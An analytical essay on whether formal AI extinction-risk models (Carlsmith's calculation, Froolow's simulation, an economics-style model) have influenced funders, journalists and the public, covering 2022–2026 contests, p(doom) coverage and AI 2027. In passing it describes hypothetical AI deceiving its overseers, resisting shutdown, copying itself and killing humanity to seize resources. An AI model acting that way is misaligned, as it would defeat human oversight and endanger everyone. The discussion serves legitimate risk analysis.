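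The 15% did not come from a risk model. Beckstead described the fund's figures as fair betting odds and said they weren't grounded in detailed, empirically confirmed models. But he found Carlsmith's estimates fairly reasonable, though perhaps a little low in total, and said he would probably change his own estimate if someone convinced him that the individual premises deserved very different probabilities. He also said the existing reviews of Carlsmith's report had been helpful but would not have won a large prize. That suggests none of them had come close to halving or doubling Beckstead's estimate, even though he liked the framework they used.

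The test never produced a result. FTX filed for bankruptcy before the contest closed, the fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes would very probably go unpaid.

Open Philanthropy (2023) ran a smaller successor to the Future Fund's contest, with $225,000 for six winners and without the Future Fund's fixed thresholds. Schukraft (2023) reports in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that it received 135 entries. Froolow's simulation of the six steps won $25,000. Other winners argued that financial markets weren't expecting transformative AI within 30 years, or that AI systems are less than 1% likely to hide bad aims during training by default. The judges sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a view they rejected. We can tell from the prizes which essays the judges found useful, but not whether any of them changed the funder's estimate,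 because the announcement doesn't give its probabilities from before and after the contest.

Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for the 2022 persuasion tournament, which Schukraft called the best recent challenge to the funder's views on AI. The challenge came from forecasts by people who had thought hard about the question, rather than from a new risk model. Open Philanthropy had already recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's future research. This funding is the clearest link between work on AI risk estimates and a spending decision, but it paid for more forecasting and doesn't show that anyone moved money towards or away from a particular safeguard.

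### Long arguments, small movements

The tournament is also evidence that the models don't strongly influence beliefs, because neither its months of discussion nor the smaller follow-up resolved the disagreement over AI risk.

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* suggests that the superforecasters may have had a more general reason for doubt, since they agreed with the experts on many quantitative predictions about future AI. Someone can find no flaw in any particular step of an argument and still think that long, abstract arguments often go wrong in ways nobody spots. Carlsmith's calculation has no step for this doubt, so a sceptic who holds it has to lower some other probability to get the total they believe, and then defend a number that isn't the real source of the disagreement. The flawed-argument formula described earlier would represent the doubt separately.

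The participants mostly exchanged arguments and evidence rather than finished risk models, so the tournament can't show that a good model would have failed to persuade them.

### Cowen's demand for a model

In May 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen argued on the podcast EconTalk (linked in his post *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*) that people worried about AI needed to make a more convincing case. According to excerpts in *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*, he had asked well-informed people for a mathematical model of how the world was supposed to end, and concluded that nobody had made one in 20 years. He said that COVID and climate change have models that anyone can inspect and that researchers then test against data.

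Taken literally, Cowen's claim was wrong, because Carlsmith's calculation, Froolow's simulation and the MTAIR map already existed. One person who replied pointed him to Carlsmith's report but predicted that he wouldn't like it, because it was simple and conjunctive. Cowen's complaint was much stronger if a model has to be tested against data, as his comparison implied.

Some replies rejected that standard. In the LessWrong version of the discussion, one reader imagined someone ten million years ago trying to show that the descendants of chimpanzees might threaten the descendants of ground sloths. With no trend of rising sloth deaths to extrapolate, the modeller would have had to speculate about the invention of weapons, which a sceptic could have dismissed as a story. The example shows that a danger can be real even if no data points to it in advance, but it doesn't help anyone tell a real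 danger from an imaginary one, which was the purpose of Cowen's test.

Another reader offered $300 for a model of the narrower question of how much more capable an AI becomes for each unit of resources that people or the AI itself invest in improving it. In some feedback loops, such as machines that mine the materials for more machines, growth is exponential until the materials run out. In others, such as a program that repeatedly optimises its own code, each round gains less and improvement soon levels off. Many arguments about sudden takeover depend on which kind of loop AI research turns out to be.

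Participants in a prediction market bet on whether Cowen would publicly acknowledge by 15 October 2023 that somebody had developed an actual mathematical model. One participant sent him a simple simulation in which alignment improves at first, then collapses once AI systems become better at deceiving people than people are at overseeing them. According to the participant, Cowen agreed that the simulation was cool but not actual evidence.

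*A Basic Economics-Style Model of AI Existential Risk*, written later, says that people in the field had basically ignored Cowen's challenge. Many thought that the case was clear without a formal model, that a modeller could get any answer by choosing the assumptions, and that Cowen didn't seem open to persuasion. There were a few responses, including *Modeling p(doom) with TrojanGDP*.

The economics-style model starts from a textbook market in which consumers own goods and trade them. One consumer is a superintelligent AI, which may kill all the others before trading begins and take what they own. It chooses *k* = 1 to kill them or *k* = 0 to trade, and its budget is

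(1 − *k*) × (value of its own goods) + *k* × (value of everyone's goods)

Since the AI always prefers more goods, killing everyone is never worse for it than trading. If it owns 20% of the world's goods, it can have the equivalent of 20% by trading or 100% by force.

The result follows from an assumption that force always works and the AI loses nothing by using it. If a failed attack left the AI with nothing, and the AI cared only about its average share, it would attack only if its chance of success were above 20%. The model also leaves out production, so the AI loses nothing when the people who make things die. The author admits that adding the option to kill feels almost like cheating and doesn't expect it to change many minds. The model was meant to make sceptics say which assumption they reject. It does that well, and it supplies a vocabulary that economists already use.

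The economics paper *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk* estimates how much it would be worth spending to lower the danger. In most of its simulations, spending at least 1% of GDP a year for a decade was worthwhile even for people who ignore future generations, and the average across a range of Monte Carlo simulations was above 8%. But the size of the extinction risk is an input to the model, so a reader who thinks the risk is tiny and that spending would hardly reduce it can use the same equations to justify spending nothing.

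### Can a shared model settle a dispute?

Modellers' favourite example of a model that changed a decision concerns 27 oil and gas platforms off southern California that are nearing the end of their working lives. Environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen and government agencies disagreed for decades about what to do with them. The two main options were to remove each platform completely or to cut it off 85 feet below the waterline and leave the rest as an artificial reef.

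Henrion, Bernstein and Swamy (2015), in *A Multi-Attribute Decision Analysis for Decommissioning Offshore Oil and Gas Platforms*, describe the software they built to compare the options. Users could choose how much weight to give objectives such as cost and environmental impact. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* credits this model with getting 20 of 22 organisations to agree on the same plan, which California made law in 2010 with almost no opposition.

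The count of 20 comes from interested parties. Lumina, whose chief executive co-wrote the platform study, also makes the software behind the MTAIR calculator. Some support comes from the Ocean Science Trust, which managed the study for California and says that the bill changed to reflect some of the study's major findings. Lumina's *From controversy to consensus* reports that the project won a 2014 professional award whose criteria included its effect on the decision. None of this shows what the organisations would have agreed to without the model.

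The agreement has also achieved less than its fame suggests. Byrd (2025) argues in *Amended Reefing Legislation Is Needed To Spur Decommissioning* that the law won't get the platforms decommissioned unless it is changed. One of them, Habitat, stopped producing in 2016, and according to Byrd's summary, its final decommissioning application was still pending.

The case applies only partly to AI. The organisations were arguing about structures that engineers could inspect, with costs they could estimate. Much of the dispute was about how to trade one objective against another, and a model with adjustable weights is well suited to that. People who disagree about AI takeover often all want humanity to survive but disagree about whether the danger exists. Moving a slider from 5% to 50% shows where they disagree but gives neither side a reason to change its estimate.

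A dispute over safeguards would be a better match. A government could list a few options, such as outside testing or limits on access to dangerous capabilities, and let companies, researchers and civil-society groups enter their own probabilities and costs. They might find that they prefer the same option even though they disagree about the total risk, as in the example of the government inspectorate. The closest precedent is the workshop on the MTAIR calculator, but its participants had no decision to make.

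### A number and a name

On 8 September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and put his probability of this above 10% within the next decade. Jacob Coxon, who had just left the company, was giving similar warnings. The story spread quickly. A Tom's Hardware headline, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, included the figure, the time frame and Hubinger's occupation.

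Axios published an explainer the next day with a list of other people's estimates, including 99.99% from the researcher Roman Yampolskiy, about 20% from Elon Musk and 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It described some routes to disaster, such as an AI that copies itself and resists shutdown, and included a chart from an expert survey. It didn't connect the routes to the estimates, so readers couldn't tell whether Yampolskiy and Musk disagree about how hard AI is to control or about whether people would notice in time.

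Hubinger's post, as reporters quoted it, had no calculation for them to leave out, but they could have used Carlsmith's six steps to explain what a person has to believe to reach 10%. *Time* used the same format again in October, when it described an essay by the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, with a personal estimate of about 50%.

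Even an estimate as simple as Hubinger's can be misreported. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes the ten-year deadline correctly but then describes the estimate as a chance of extinction by 2030. If the yearly risk were constant, a 10% risk over ten years would be only about 4% by the end of 2030.

Shendruk mainly objects that p(doom) looks like a statistic but is a hunch, and that readers accept it because of the speaker's reputation. She thinks an agreed method wouldn't help, because there is nothing to put into the equations and averaging baseless numbers produces another baseless number. Her objection describes Hubinger's post fairly, but it is too sweeping as a verdict on risk models, since the cybercrime models start from recorded attacks and researchers can measure how much AI helps a novice. It is much harder to answer for the later steps in a takeover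 argument.

Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, explains why the same figure might affect audiences differently. Technical people often attach probabilities to uncertain beliefs so that they can compare and revise them. Most other people, including journalists, hear "10%" from someone with "alignment science" in their job title and assume it is based on evidence. Gold wants researchers to explain how things could go wrong and leave the number out.

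The economist Tim Harford points out in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) that forecasters normally earn trust by making predictions with deadlines and waiting to see whether they come true, which doesn't work for human extinction. He adds that people make predictions for many reasons besides accuracy, including to attract attention. An accurate forecast may also be useless. A mainframe maker once forecast the world's demand for computing power without asking what kind of machines would supply it, so even a perfect forecast would not have warned the company about laptops and game consoles.

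That last argument counts more against a bare p(doom) than against a risk model, which has to specify the events leading to the final number. Harford is also one of the few commentators who reported something more systematic. He cites AIRO's forecasts and thinks we might learn something about the larger losses from its questions about smaller, observable ones.

Benthall (2026) was one of the few people who asked for a structure. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, he proposed a standard formula for risk: hazard × exposure × vulnerability. If a $200,000 house has a 1% chance each year of a flood that would destroy half its value, the expected loss is 0.01 × $200,000 × 0.5, or $1,000 a year. Benthall thought the public debate had been vague about the hazard, because "AI" could mean almost anything.

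### Did the coverage change anything?

Within days of the CNN interview in which Coxon discussed extinction by 2030, AI company leaders were calling for slower development. In *AIpocalypse Now*, Ferguson (2026) presents the two events as connected, but their order is weak evidence for that. Public concern had other sources, including a recent AI-powered hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the leaders may already have been planning their statements. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) complained that journalists rarely distinguished between what Coxon knew from working at the companies and what was speculation.

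A resignation and one person's estimate received far more attention than any of the risk models described here. Any effect this coverage had on the companies' decisions did not depend on a published calculation.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Some people read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about present harms, which remained the greater worry. This is evidence against Shendruk and Harford's claim that talk of extinction distracts people from other dangers. However, the experiments measured people's answers soon after they read a headline, so they can't show how weeks of coverage affect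 what newspapers or lawmakers pay attention to.

### A mathematician starts reading

Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, is a useful case between the specialists and the public. He had the training to follow any calculation in this field, but until 2026 he worried more about climate change and avoided thinking hard about AI. He explains how that changed in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026).

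First, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced, immediately after receiving his own Fields Medal, that he was leaving mathematical research to work on AI safety. He then invited Gowers to advise a new institute. Gowers learned disturbing details of the Hugging Face hack. Another mathematician gave him *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which he read within 24 hours and found better than he had expected. Gowers had also planned to discuss a paper by Tsimerman and Andrew Critch that classifies the ways AI might kill everyone and gives a scenario for each. Classifying these ways is the first stage of building a risk model, so model structure did play a part.

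Gowers describes the debate as layers of objections and replies. He had earlier objected that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill people. That objection belonged to the first layer, and he hadn't known the standard replies to it. A list of probabilities wouldn't have helped him, because he needed to know why people gave the numbers they did.

He does calculate that if mathematicians could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save 0.1% of the world's population on average, or more than eight million lives. The result is the same whether the total risk is 2% or 50%, so he could decide that the subject deserved his time without settling the disagreement between Carlsmith and Soares.

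### *AI 2027*

The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Its story follows a fictional company month by month as its AI takes over its research, and in one of two endings the AI kills humanity. A forecasting model, described in separate technical supplements, simulates when AI could replace the best programmers.

Vice President JD Vance said in an interview the following month that he had read the story. Specialists, meanwhile, argued about the simulation. titotal pointed out that in one version, each doubling in the length of task that AI can complete takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, infinitely many doublings take 5 / 0.1, or 50 months. The curve therefore reaches infinity in just over four years, however short the tasks are at the start. Someone who had read only the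 story would have had no reason to come across this serious criticism of the model.

The scenario had well-known authors and a polished website as well as a story, and Vance's remark doesn't indicate which part of it he found persuasive. This case therefore doesn't show that stories spread while models don't.

### Why the models stay among specialists

The best-supported explanation is where the models are published and discussed. Froolow's essays, the MTAIR calculator and most of the replies to Cowen appeared on forums whose readers already follow AI risk. This also distorts the evidence of influence, because people on those forums write down their probabilities and their reasons for changing them, while someone who became worried after hearing about Carlsmith's argument from a friend would leave no record.

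Technical difficulty is a weaker explanation. It may apply to simulations, where even specialists have confused means with medians. But Carlsmith's calculation only requires multiplying six numbers, and journalists routinely explain harder things when they cover elections. Nobody seems to have tested whether readers would follow the calculation.

Press coverage probably also drops the conditions attached to an estimate. Carlsmith's 5% concerns one kind of AI, one kind of catastrophe and a deadline of 2070, and a headline has room for perhaps one of these. Shendruk's changed deadline and the Forecasting Research Institute's misreading of its own 23% figure show that careful people make such mistakes, but not that editors avoid conditional results.

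Several commentators clearly distrust invented numbers. Their readers may too, but that is a guess. This distrust could also create demand for models, as it did with Cowen and Benthall, who objected that there was no calculation they could inspect.

Gowers's account fits the idea that stories and incidents persuade people more than models do, and the headline experiments show that a few alarming words can raise concern. Neither compares a story with a model. A direct test would give one group only Hubinger's 10% figure, a second group six steps whose probabilities multiply to 10%, and a third group a story that covers the same steps without numbers. A month later, researchers could measure how worried each group was, which policies it supported, and whether its members could name the step they doubted most.
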